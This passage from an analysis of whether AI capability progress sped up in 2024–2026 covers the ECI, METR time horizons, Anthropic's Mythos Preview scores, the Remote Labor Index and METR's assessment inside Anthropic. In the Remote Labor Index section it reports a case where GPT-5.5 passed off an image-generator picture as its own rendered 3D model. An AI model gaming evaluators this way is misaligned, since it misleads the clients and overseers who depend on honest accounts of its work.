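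To guard against this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first uses only models that set a record on release. The second uses the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third gives each day the best score available on that day. The fourth draws a straight line from each record to the next, so that a long wait between releases no longer looks like a standstill. The main conclusions were the same with all four.

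Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index was clearly too fast to fit a single straight line. Across the three measures, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Other accelerating curves came close on each measure. When Epoch AI dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time, several other curves took first place, so it doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate or shape of the curve. It also warns that the test can't separate the effect of reasoning from other changes in the same few months, when developers began to train models with more reinforcement learning and let them use more computing power while answering.

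Cross-validation penalizes a curve that follows the noise in old scores, but it can't correct for the choice of which curves to test. Epoch AI knew by 2026 that reasoning models had been important, and it included a curve that changes exactly when they arrived. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to propose that curve. The finding that progress sped up doesn't depend on including it, because several curves that use no information about reasoning models also outperform the straight line.

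### The exception, WeirdML V2

On the WeirdML V2 index, the straight line predicted best. Epoch AI first adjusted each raw score on this index for guessing and for questions on which even a perfect program can't reach 100%. If guessing earns 25% and the highest possible score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50%. Without this adjustment, models near the floor or the ceiling would seem to improve more slowly than they really do.

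Epoch AI suggests that the result could be due to the test's tight limits on attempts and tools, or to the short record from before reasoning models. With such a short record, noise may be hiding a speed-up. If the limits explain the result, the speed-up is real but confined to the kinds of work that developers train for, and progress on other work may have continued at its old pace. Giving the models more attempts and the usual tools would help to decide between the two explanations.

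Epoch AI also warns that its other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Companies have deliberately worked on both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically. Since the three measures test similar skills, agreement among them is weaker support than it would be if they covered different fields. A measure of legal advice, teaching or management would have added more than another measure of mathematics.

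### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

A one-time speed-up in 2024 and a continuing acceleration look alike in a short series, but they lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an index gains 8 points a year until 2024 and 16 points a year from then on. It gains 64 points in the next four years. If the yearly gain instead keeps rising by 4 points, from 16 to 20, 24 and 28, the total is 88. The difference soon becomes very large if the growth is hyperbolic. A score of 10/(10 − *t*), with *t* in years, takes five years to go from 1 to 2, four more to reach 10, and less than eleven months to go from there to 100.

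The three fits in the first table used no scores from 2026, so those scores can test them. Claude Fable 5 set a new record on 9 June 2026 with an ECI of 162.5. Extended to that day, the straight line gives 156.9, the broken line 162.9 and the parabola 163.4. Epoch AI has recalculated the index since December, which moved some scores by about a point, but that is too little to explain why the straight line is almost six points too low. The new score therefore supports a speed-up in 2024.

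The same test can't distinguish the broken line from the parabola, because they were only half a point apart in June. They will be about 2 points apart in January 2027 and 7 points apart a year later. Until then, most of the evidence has to come from the shape of the trend since 2024.

Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record and another to the 10 earlier or non-reasoning models that had led their own group. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the other by 6. When reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line started 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

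A simple test for further acceleration is to add a break to the reasoning models' line. With a break at GPT-5, released in August 2025 near the middle of the series, the slope is 12.6 points a year before and 15.6 after. That would be a speed-up of about a quarter, but the break reduces the squared errors by only 14%, slightly too little to offset the AIC penalty for even one extra parameter. The straight line is therefore the better description, though 13 scores are too few to rule out a speed-up of that size.

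The public index didn't show any sign of further acceleration in the summer of 2026 either. No model released between Claude Fable 5 and mid-August beat Fable 5's score, while the trend line rose to 164.5. The record was then 2 points below the line, still within the range Epoch AI expects for a new record-setter. If the trend holds, the best model at the start of 2027 should score about 170, with a 90% range of 166 to 176.

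*METR Time Horizons* argues that growth in time horizons, which has been faster since 2024, will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget and can't expand as fast as before. METR's measurements in November 2026 didn't yet show this slowdown.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 many people thought a second speed-up had begun. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and published a system card, a report of its tests of the model. The card introduced the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted a broken line to the AECI scores of its record-setting models, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn.

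The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, gives the slopes that produce the lowest and highest ratios.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | Models after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 1 |

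The scores are the same in both rows, and the slope before the break hardly changes. Most of the difference comes from the time between the break and the release of Mythos Preview, which came out 134 days after Opus 4.5 and 61 days after Opus 4.6. If a model scores 6 points above the old trend, those points add about 16 points a year to the slope when spread over 134 days, and about 36 when spread over 61. A break one week before the announcement would have given an even larger ratio.

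Short intervals magnify other errors too. At 67.4 points a year, the fitted line rises 11.3 points in 61 days. If Anthropic had announced a model with the same score a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9. A score 3 points lower on the original date would have made it a little over 3. An error of 3 points is plausible because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left few that could measure it precisely.

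Anthropic wrote in its card that the error bars are quite large, the data points are few, and the choice of benchmarks is the greatest source of uncertainty. The company tried removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as of each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend on the day it comes out. An upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot with the method. Anthropic said of the faster pace that "we do not know if this trend will continue".

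The essay worked out what would happen if it did, using a speed-up of about 3 times, near the middle of the range. That would cut the doubling time of METR's time horizon from three months to one. Seven doublings from Mythos Preview's estimated 87 hours would give a horizon of 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. The essay called this unlikely and said Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. This caution was justified, because in November the best models had a horizon of about one working week.

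### Opus 4.7 and the old line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 system card compares both models with a line through the company's eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above.

Yet Opus 4.7 didn't change the slope ratio, because Anthropic's method counts only models that beat every earlier one, and Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview. This rule makes sense for tracking the best available ability, but it includes unexpectedly high scores and excludes disappointing ones. Without Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 would probably have been the next point on the chart. With the break at Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7's score implies a slope about 1.4 times the old one, while Mythos Preview's implies about 3.6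 times.

Opus 4.7 is not proof that Mythos Preview's jump was a fluke, because the two models were different products. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes its position above the trend to its size. If he is right, Anthropic gained a few months by building a bigger model and could repeat the gain only with a similar increase in size, while models of the usual size were still improving at the usual pace.

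The jump also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. By outside estimates, the AECI score of Mythos Preview converts to about 161 on Epoch AI's public scale, and Todd had heard that even this was slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line for the best model from any company stood at about 159.5 that day, with a range of roughly 157 to 164. Anthropic had been behind until then, with Opus 4.6 scoring 155.0 in February, when the line was at 157.1. A company can improve faster than its own past trend by catching up with its rivals, without the field as a whole speeding up.

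### What the evidence supported in April 2026

By the end of April 2026, the evidence was strong enough to be confident that AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, at least in mathematics and programming. Data from dozens of models showed the speed-up on several measures, regardless of how the data were prepared.

The evidence for a second speed-up came from one model, Mythos Preview. The analyst should have accepted that it was unusually good for its date, about five months ahead of Anthropic's old trend, without fitting a new slope to it. A single high score is equally consistent with a lucky result, a one-off jump or a faster pace, and only scores from later models can distinguish them. If the result was luck, the next large models would return to the old trend line. If it was a one-off jump, they would stay the same distance above the line, and if the pace had increased, they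 would move steadily further above it. The analyst also should not have quoted "between 1.86 and 4.3 times" as an error bar, because the range reflects only the choice of breakpoint, not the uncertainty in the score.

The time needed to detect a speed-up can be estimated in advance, and it is longer for smaller speed-ups. If the pace on Epoch AI's index doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the record score would leave the expected range in about five months. If the pace rose by a quarter, the record would still be well inside the range after half a year. Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend, and whether Mythos Preview could complete six-hour tasks with an 80% success rate.

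The next releases did little to settle the question on Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), published on 28 May, concluded that this model did not go beyond Mythos Preview either, so the company's chart gained no new record. Claude Fable 5, released twelve days later, was the first Anthropic model to lead Epoch AI's index since reasoning models appeared, but it was only half a point above the public trend line. The case for a second speed-up, at least inside Anthropic, became much stronger in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025.

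## Ruling out changes in tests, training targets and reporting

Scores on the ECI and on METR's tasks have risen faster since 2024, but this can happen even when the underlying ability isn't improving faster. Over the same period, developers changed what they trained models to do, how often they released them and how much computing power they used for each answer, while researchers replaced many of the tests. Any of these changes can make a chart of scores steeper, but each would also leave other evidence.

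### Leaked test questions

Contamination happens when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then repeat an answer instead of working it out. Developers can search their data for exact copies of well-known tests, but a paraphrase or a nearly identical problem on a homework forum is much harder to find.

Leakage can make scores accelerate only if the leaked share of questions grows. A constant amount raises scores without accelerating them. If three successive models can solve 40%, 50% and 60% of a test's questions without help from leaks, and have memorised the answers to none, 5% and 25% of all the questions, chosen at random, they will score 40%, 52.5% and 70%. Their ability rises by 10 points each time, but their scores rise by 12.5 and then 17.5. Something like this could easily happen with an ageing public test, because people keep discussing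 its questions online.

If leakage explained the speed-up, models would do much worse on new or secret questions than on old public ones of the same difficulty. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and in 2025 unreleased reasoning models reached its gold-medal standard. Unsolved problems guard against leakage even better, because nobody has written down the answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. But a handful of successes can't show whether progress sped up. Showing that requires a private test that researchers give to successive models, such as the Remote Labor Index described below.

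### Training for the kinds of task in the tests

A developer can train for a test without seeing its questions by writing thousands of similar tasks, letting a model attempt them and reinforcing the attempts that score well. The model does get better at such tasks, but it may not have improved as much at everything else.

This explanation implies that progress sped up where developers concentrated their training and much less elsewhere. The evidence fits this fairly well. In 2025, models improved most at the skills developers had targeted, especially programming and mathematics. WeirdML V2, which tests models under conditions they haven't trained for, shows no speed-up.

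Researchers can also test models on tasks that anyone is unlikely to train for. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes one such test, EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. A person would learn from the early games and play the later ones better, but Epoch AI has found little evidence that models do. The test is too new to have a trend, but in a few years its results could show whether progress on unfamiliar tasks is keeping up with progress on familiar ones.

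Even a test like this stops being unfamiliar once developers take an interest in it. On RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and its predecessor scored 27.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The gain could come from broader ability or from new training in robotics. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because developers publish little about their training tasks.

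### The choice of new benchmarks

People who write benchmarks want to distinguish between current models, so they tend to test skills that are just beginning to improve. New benchmarks therefore over-represent skills that are improving quickly.

Changing the mix of tests can make measured progress accelerate even when each skill improves at a constant rate. Suppose that programming ability rises by 2 units a year and all other ability by 1, and neither rate changes. If a quarter of the tests are about programming, the average score rises by 1.25 units a year. If test-writers then add programming tests until they make up three quarters of the total, the average rises by 1.75 units a year, which is 40% faster.

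Developers also choose which results to publish. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that once a model family scores high on a benchmark, its developer tends to use that benchmark less for later models or drop it. Anthropic's results table for Fable 5.2 includes FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2 and OSWorld 2.1, all updated versions of earlier tests. It omits SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, which were standard in 2025.

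Giving new models an old test can show whether progress has sped up without changes in the test affecting the result. GPQA Diamond has used the same graduate-level science questions since 2023. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 2 scored 35% on it in July 2023, o1-mini 60% in September 2024 and Grok 4 87% in July 2025. After a correction for guessing, which would score about 25%, the log-odds of success rose by about 1.5 a year between the first two models and 2.1 a year between the last two, a speed-up of about 40%.

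A speed-up of 40% is less than half the speed-up on the ECI, which would make sense if new benchmarks had exaggerated the change. But three scores are very weak evidence. If Claude 2 had scored three points higher, the speed-up would be about 70%, and if it had scored three points lower, only 13%. The questions are also public, so some of the later gain could come from models having trained on them.

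### A fault that two measures may share

Epoch AI found that the ECI and METR's time horizon both began rising faster in 2024. Each result supports the other only if the same fault did not cause both.

METR's task set combines a collection of very short tasks with one of much longer tasks, and the ECI combines older benchmarks with those released since 2024. The best models moved from the first group to the second at around the same time on both scales. If the second group separates models more sharply, steady improvement will seem to speed up when models reach it.

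Longer tasks should separate models more sharply because small differences in reliability at each step compound. Suppose a long task consists of 20 steps, and an agent has to get every one right. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete 12% of such tasks, and one that succeeds at 95% will complete 36%.

METR fits one curve per agent, with the same steepness for short and long tasks. As a result, changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on the shortest tasks to successes lowers its time horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and drops below 50% at a shorter task length. The bend in METR's trend also comes where agents complete about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where no short tasks are left to complete.

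The ECI corrects for such differences by giving each benchmark its own steepness, though this correction is open to the equal-intervals objection. Newer benchmarks come out 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the mathematical penalty that limits extreme values. This difference is consistent with either a shared fault or a correction that worked.

Some of the speed-up is hard to explain this way. The first GPT-4 already had a time horizon of several minutes in March 2023, well beyond the shortest tasks, so the best models had by then passed the point where the two collections join. METR's doubling time is still clearly shorter for models since 2024 than for models since 2023, and the join is unlikely to explain that difference. Progress on GPQA Diamond, which has no such join, also seems to have sped up.

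The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is therefore some evidence, but much weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures would be. The early 2026 measurements are also noisy. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" after Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the previous months' apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

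### More frequent releases

When companies release models more often, the best public model is closer to the best internal one, which adds a one-off gain to the trend. Releases did become more frequent. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for longer than any other model has, while four reasoning models in a row set new records between September 2024 and April 2025.

Shorter delays between research and release would add too little to explain the bend. Suppose the average delay fell from six months to one. At the old pace of about 8 points a year on the ECI, the five months saved would add about 3.5 points. By November 2025, the record was about 12 points higher than it would have been if the old pace had continued, so even this generous assumption accounts for less than a third of the difference.

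A shorter delay can also raise the record only once. The trend should then return to its old slope, but it had not done so by the summer of 2026. Epoch AI found the same speed-up when it counted only the main numbered releases from three companies. If a company instead keeps its best model to itself for months, progress looks slower to the public than it is.

### More computing power per answer

Reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer, and users or testers can often choose how much reasoning a model does. A chart that compares an old model's quick reply with a new model's answer after long reasoning combines the effects of a better model and more computation per answer.

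The budgets have become large. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task in one firm's set of tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It wrote 275 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models.

If each tenfold increase in computing power per answer adds the same number of points, switching from short answers to long ones produces a jump. Progress stays faster after that only if developers keep multiplying the computing power per answer or find better ways to use it. The ECI shows both a jump when reasoning models arrived and a steeper slope since, so the initial switch can't explain the acceleration alone.

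Testers would have to give old and new models the same amount to spend to find out how much of the slope comes from larger budgets. That test would be stricter but not always more useful. Someone who needs a difficult program written may be glad to pay $26 for it, and for that person the ability is real as long as the answer costs less than a programmer.

### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

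Developers also began to use much more computing power for reinforcement learning. Because they started from very little, they could increase this amount far faster than their total computing power, but only for a time.

Suppose a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, and the part used for reinforcement learning starts at 0.1% of the total and grows a hundredfold a year. Reinforcement learning's share then grows 20-fold a year and reaches half after about two years. From then on, its compute can grow only about as fast as the total. If ability rises with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, the yearly gain from it is proportional to ln 100, or 4.6, in the first two years and ln 5, or 1.6, afterwards. Models keep their earlier gains, but the yearly gain falls by almost two thirds.

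Todd applied the same reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview and thought the most plausible explanation for its high scores was a one-off increase in training compute or a fluke.

Reasoning models alone don't easily explain when the speed-up began. A line with one break, fitted to METR's record-setting models, changes slope in early 2024, about half a year before the first reasoning model came out. Repeating the fit thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, puts 90% of the breaks between January 2023 and May 2024.

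One possibility is that developers used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers before they released models that reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was not a reasoning model, but it was so good at programming that some people suspected it had been trained this way. Cleaner training data is another possibility. Training on human ratings can be ruled out because OpenAI was already using it in 2022. But the date of the break may be too uncertain to point to any cause, since Epoch AI's fit to METR's results put it in October 2024, half a year away from the date given by another fit to much the same data.

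Only the one-off explanation leads to the forecast of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The early-2026 version of that forecast was that METR's doubling time would lengthen from about 3.5 months to the original 7 months by around the end of the year.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 5.3 hours. A year later, the best horizon would have been about 57 hours if the doubling time had stayed at 3.5 months, about 32 hours if the old pace had returned gradually over the year, and about 18 hours if it had returned at once. By November 2026 the best models had reached about a working week, or 40 hours. This rules out an immediate return to the old pace, but a partial slowdown is still possible, especially since METR had changed its tasks.

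The ECI evidence is clearer for the first half of the year. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. At the pre-2024 pace, the record would have reached about 158.6 by June 2026, almost four points below Claude Fable 5's score that month.

The forecast slowdown hadn't clearly arrived by late 2026, but the forecast also allowed for 2027. Outsiders don't know how much computing power the companies now spend on reinforcement learning. If it already makes up half of the computing power used for training and the pace still holds, the one-off explanation becomes less plausible, but if it makes up only a tenth, the slowdown may still be coming.

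### Paid work and the Remote Labor Index

A test made of real commissions avoids several of these problems. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected past projects from freelancers, most of them on the platform Upwork, and kept 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

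An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private, and none of the descriptions turn up in a web search. The published scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so they seem to include the ten public ones. Memorising all ten would add only about 4 percentage points to a model's score. The projects also stay the same from year to year, so nobody can swap in ones that favour the newest models.

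The best score was 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic's table gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is a very fast rise, but two scores give only an average speed. Scale Labs lists scores in between, including 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, released in June. Here is the pace between these release dates, counted from the end of October 2025 and measured in three ways.

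| Period | Best score | Points gained per month | Months per doubling | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 2.5% to 4.2% | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.16 |
| February to June 2026 | 4.2% to 15.8% | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.36 |
| June to November 2026 | 15.8% to 41.3% | 5.1 | 3.6 | 0.26 |

Progress sped up twice when measured in percentage points, but by doubling time and log-odds it sped up in the spring and slowed down after June. If the first two periods are combined, the log-odds rose at almost the same rate throughout, by 0.27 a month up to June and 0.26 a month afterwards.

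The first period is also the least certain, because 2.5% of 240 is only 6 projects and 4.2% is 10. A few lucky passes could have greatly changed the early pace. The scores since June also depend heavily on one model, Fable 5.2, which almost doubled the previous record. According to Scale Labs, that record was 21.25%, set by Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-6 Astra scored 20.83% and Fable 5.1 scored 17.92%.

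The spring speed-up is also harder to interpret because the testers changed how they ran the agents. At first, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. For the new models in mid-2026, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each agent also got up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. For the first time, a second agent, called a critic, inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

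Those changes make the test more realistic, but the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% now reflects both better models and more favorable test conditions. Rerunning Opus 4.6 under the new conditions would have shown how much each contributed. Spending can't keep rising for long, because the $150 limit is already close to the median freelancer's price.

Even the figure for Fable 5 was uncertain at first. Clark (2026) gave it as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

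The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. It adjusted the judge to match people's verdicts on four older models, whose combined pass rate was 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. Switching to the AI judge that summer would therefore have created a large apparent acceleration that came from the change of judge. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model, and a judge has to open the model to notice the substitution.

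The projects give little support for using human completion time to measure how hard a task is for AI. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything did slightly better. Current models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly. A time horizon calculated from these projects would therefore mean very little.

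Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on tests like this one to go along with real usefulness. They add that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over the whole profession. For instance, the Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client. Developers may also now train for such projects, since Anthropic publishes the score alongside its other results.

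The record also starts too late to show whether AI progress sped up in 2024, but it is strong evidence that progress in 2026 extended well beyond mathematics and programming and didn't depend on leaked questions.

The table sets out what each explanation implies and how it has fared.

| Explanation | What else it predicts | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Much lower scores on new or private tests | Large gains on private projects, so leakage is at most a small part |
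| Training for test-like tasks | Little speed-up on work developers don't train for | Partly supported by WeirdML V2, but paid work of many kinds improved quickly in 2026 |
| Choice of new benchmarks | A smaller speed-up on old tests | GPQA Diamond suggests about 40%, with wide uncertainty |
| Fault shared by the ECI and time horizon | A bend where newer tests take over | Plausible for part of the bend, so their agreement is weak confirmation |
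| More frequent releases | A one-off gain, then the old slope | Worth less than a third of the gain on the ECI, and the old slope has not returned |
| More computing power per answer | A smaller speed-up when budgets are equal | Budgets rose a great deal, but nobody has separated their effect |
| One-off gain from reinforcement learning | A slowdown in 2026 or 2027 | No clear slowdown by November 2026, with 2027 still open |

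## Measuring the pace inside one company: METR at Anthropic in 2026

Almost all the scores described so far come from models that outsiders can use. AI companies also have newer models that only their staff can use, and detailed records of how they built them. In late summer 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to many of these records, and METR published its findings on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025.

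### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, and how much of any speed-up came from AI helping with the research.

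Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the amount of computing power each kind of training used. METR also saw staff numbers, employee surveys, records of how much staff used AI, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. It interviewed about fifteen employees, some of whom explained what the internal figures meant.

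*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models. Every score for those models therefore comes from Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

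METR took no money for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

The result seems to have surprised the team. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

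### About twice the earlier pace

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the AECI's slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times its slope from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), who redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 then implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. On these trend lines, Anthropic gained 29 points in the last twelve months and 24 in the nineteen months before them. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that, by METR's own comparison, the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it.

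This is much better evidence than the slope ratios Anthropic published in April, which depended on one model, Claude Mythos Preview. An error of 3 points in the last score changes a slope measured over 61 days by 18 points a year, but changes one measured over a full year by only about 3.

As Brinsa explains, the 95% interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The ratio is also sensitive to the earlier pace, which is its denominator. If the new pace is 29 points a year, an earlier pace of 15 gives a ratio of 1.9, but 12 gives 2.4 and 18 gives 1.6. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as one reason its estimate may be too high.

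The ratio depends most on the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied this assumption, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fit the scores about equally well, so the scores can't show which is right. This is the equal-intervals problem again. If the lower part of the scale stays the same, compressing the top by a fifth turns 29 points into 23 and gives a ratio of 1.5, while stretching it by a fifth gives 35 points and a ratio of 2.3.

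METR's overall judgement also draws on interviews and on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The table uses METR's figures to show how many months one year of recent progress would have taken at the earlier pace.

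| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 23 |
| AECI, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| AECI, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times | 24 |

Every figure is above 1, so every method shows a speedup, but its size depends on the method. At 1.1 times, Anthropic's staff would hardly have noticed a difference, while at 2.9 times they would have made almost three years of progress in one year.

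### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because other companies tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did.

Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic's pace rose from 15 points a year before October 2025 to 29 afterward, while the pace of the whole field rose from 21 to 29. The ratios would be 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for the field, and they would differ only because the earlier paces were different.

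If the tests missed some of what Anthropic's older models could do, the company's true earlier pace was closer to the field's, and 1.4 is the more accurate figure. If other developers were training their models for the tests, their scores rose faster than their models' real ability. The field's measured earlier pace would then be too high, and 1.9 would be the more accurate figure for Anthropic. This second explanation works only if developers trained for the tests more as the period went on.

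A private test that nobody had trained for could help decide between the two. The Remote Labor Index comes close, but its first scores date from October 2025, just when the speed-up begins, so they don't show the earlier pace. METR seems right to allow for a figure as low as 1.3 while the question is open.

### What the unreleased models add

Mythos Preview's high score in April did not show whether Anthropic had made a one-time jump or had begun to progress faster. By October, METR had scores from later models that could help answer that question.

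If Anthropic's pace rose from 15 points a year to 29 in October 2025, its models should have been about 7 points above the old trend after six months. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend when Anthropic announced it in April, which fits a faster pace and a one-time jump about equally well. After another six months, new models would be about 14 points above the old trend if the pace had risen, but still about 6 points above it if there had been a one-time jump.

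Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and kept the same pace before and after. The unreleased models don't fit that account because they continue along the steeper line. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9 times.

The assessment dates each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so unreleased models can go on the same timeline as released ones. Mixing internal dates with public release dates could create false acceleration. Suppose a company gains 15 points in a year and always releases its models two months after its staff get them. If a chart dates the first model by its public release and the last by its internal one, the 15 points seem to take ten months, and the pace looks like 18 points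 a year.

The unreleased models' scores rule out a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. Dprkay found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the new slope starts ten weeks later, to allow time for a better model to affect the research. Since the earlier pace was 15 points a year, either ratio implies about 25 points a year from now on, instead of 29.

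Dprkay guesses that METR is right about the present pace, but that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026, which would mean progress was still accelerating during the year. Dprkay also warns that the error bars are so wide that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected. A dozen or so points probably can't settle whether the line bent once, bent gradually, or both bent and jumped.

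### The straight line on Epoch AI's chart

On the ECI, by contrast, public models show no clear change of pace around August 2025. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

METR and Epoch AI can both be right, because they measured different things. Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any company, and until 2026 that was rarely one of Anthropic's. A company that is behind can double its pace for months without affecting the record. Epoch AI also can't include unreleased models. Its record did not change in the summer of 2026, regardless of any progress inside the companies.

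The difference can't last if Anthropic releases its models about as quickly as it builds them. If the public record rises 29 points a year, it will be about 7 points above Epoch AI's line after six months. A score well above 176, the top of Epoch AI's forecast range, at the start of 2027 would therefore support a second speed-up. A score near 170 would suggest that Anthropic's pace was faster mostly because it was catching up. The AECI uses different benchmarks from the public index, so the two paces needn't match exactly.

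The most serious criticism of METR's interpretation is also based on catching up. It appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts that the pseudonymous nostalgebraist opened that year and added to after METR published. After separating the public ECI scores by company, nostalgebraist found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no change in pace that year. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible without any internal data.

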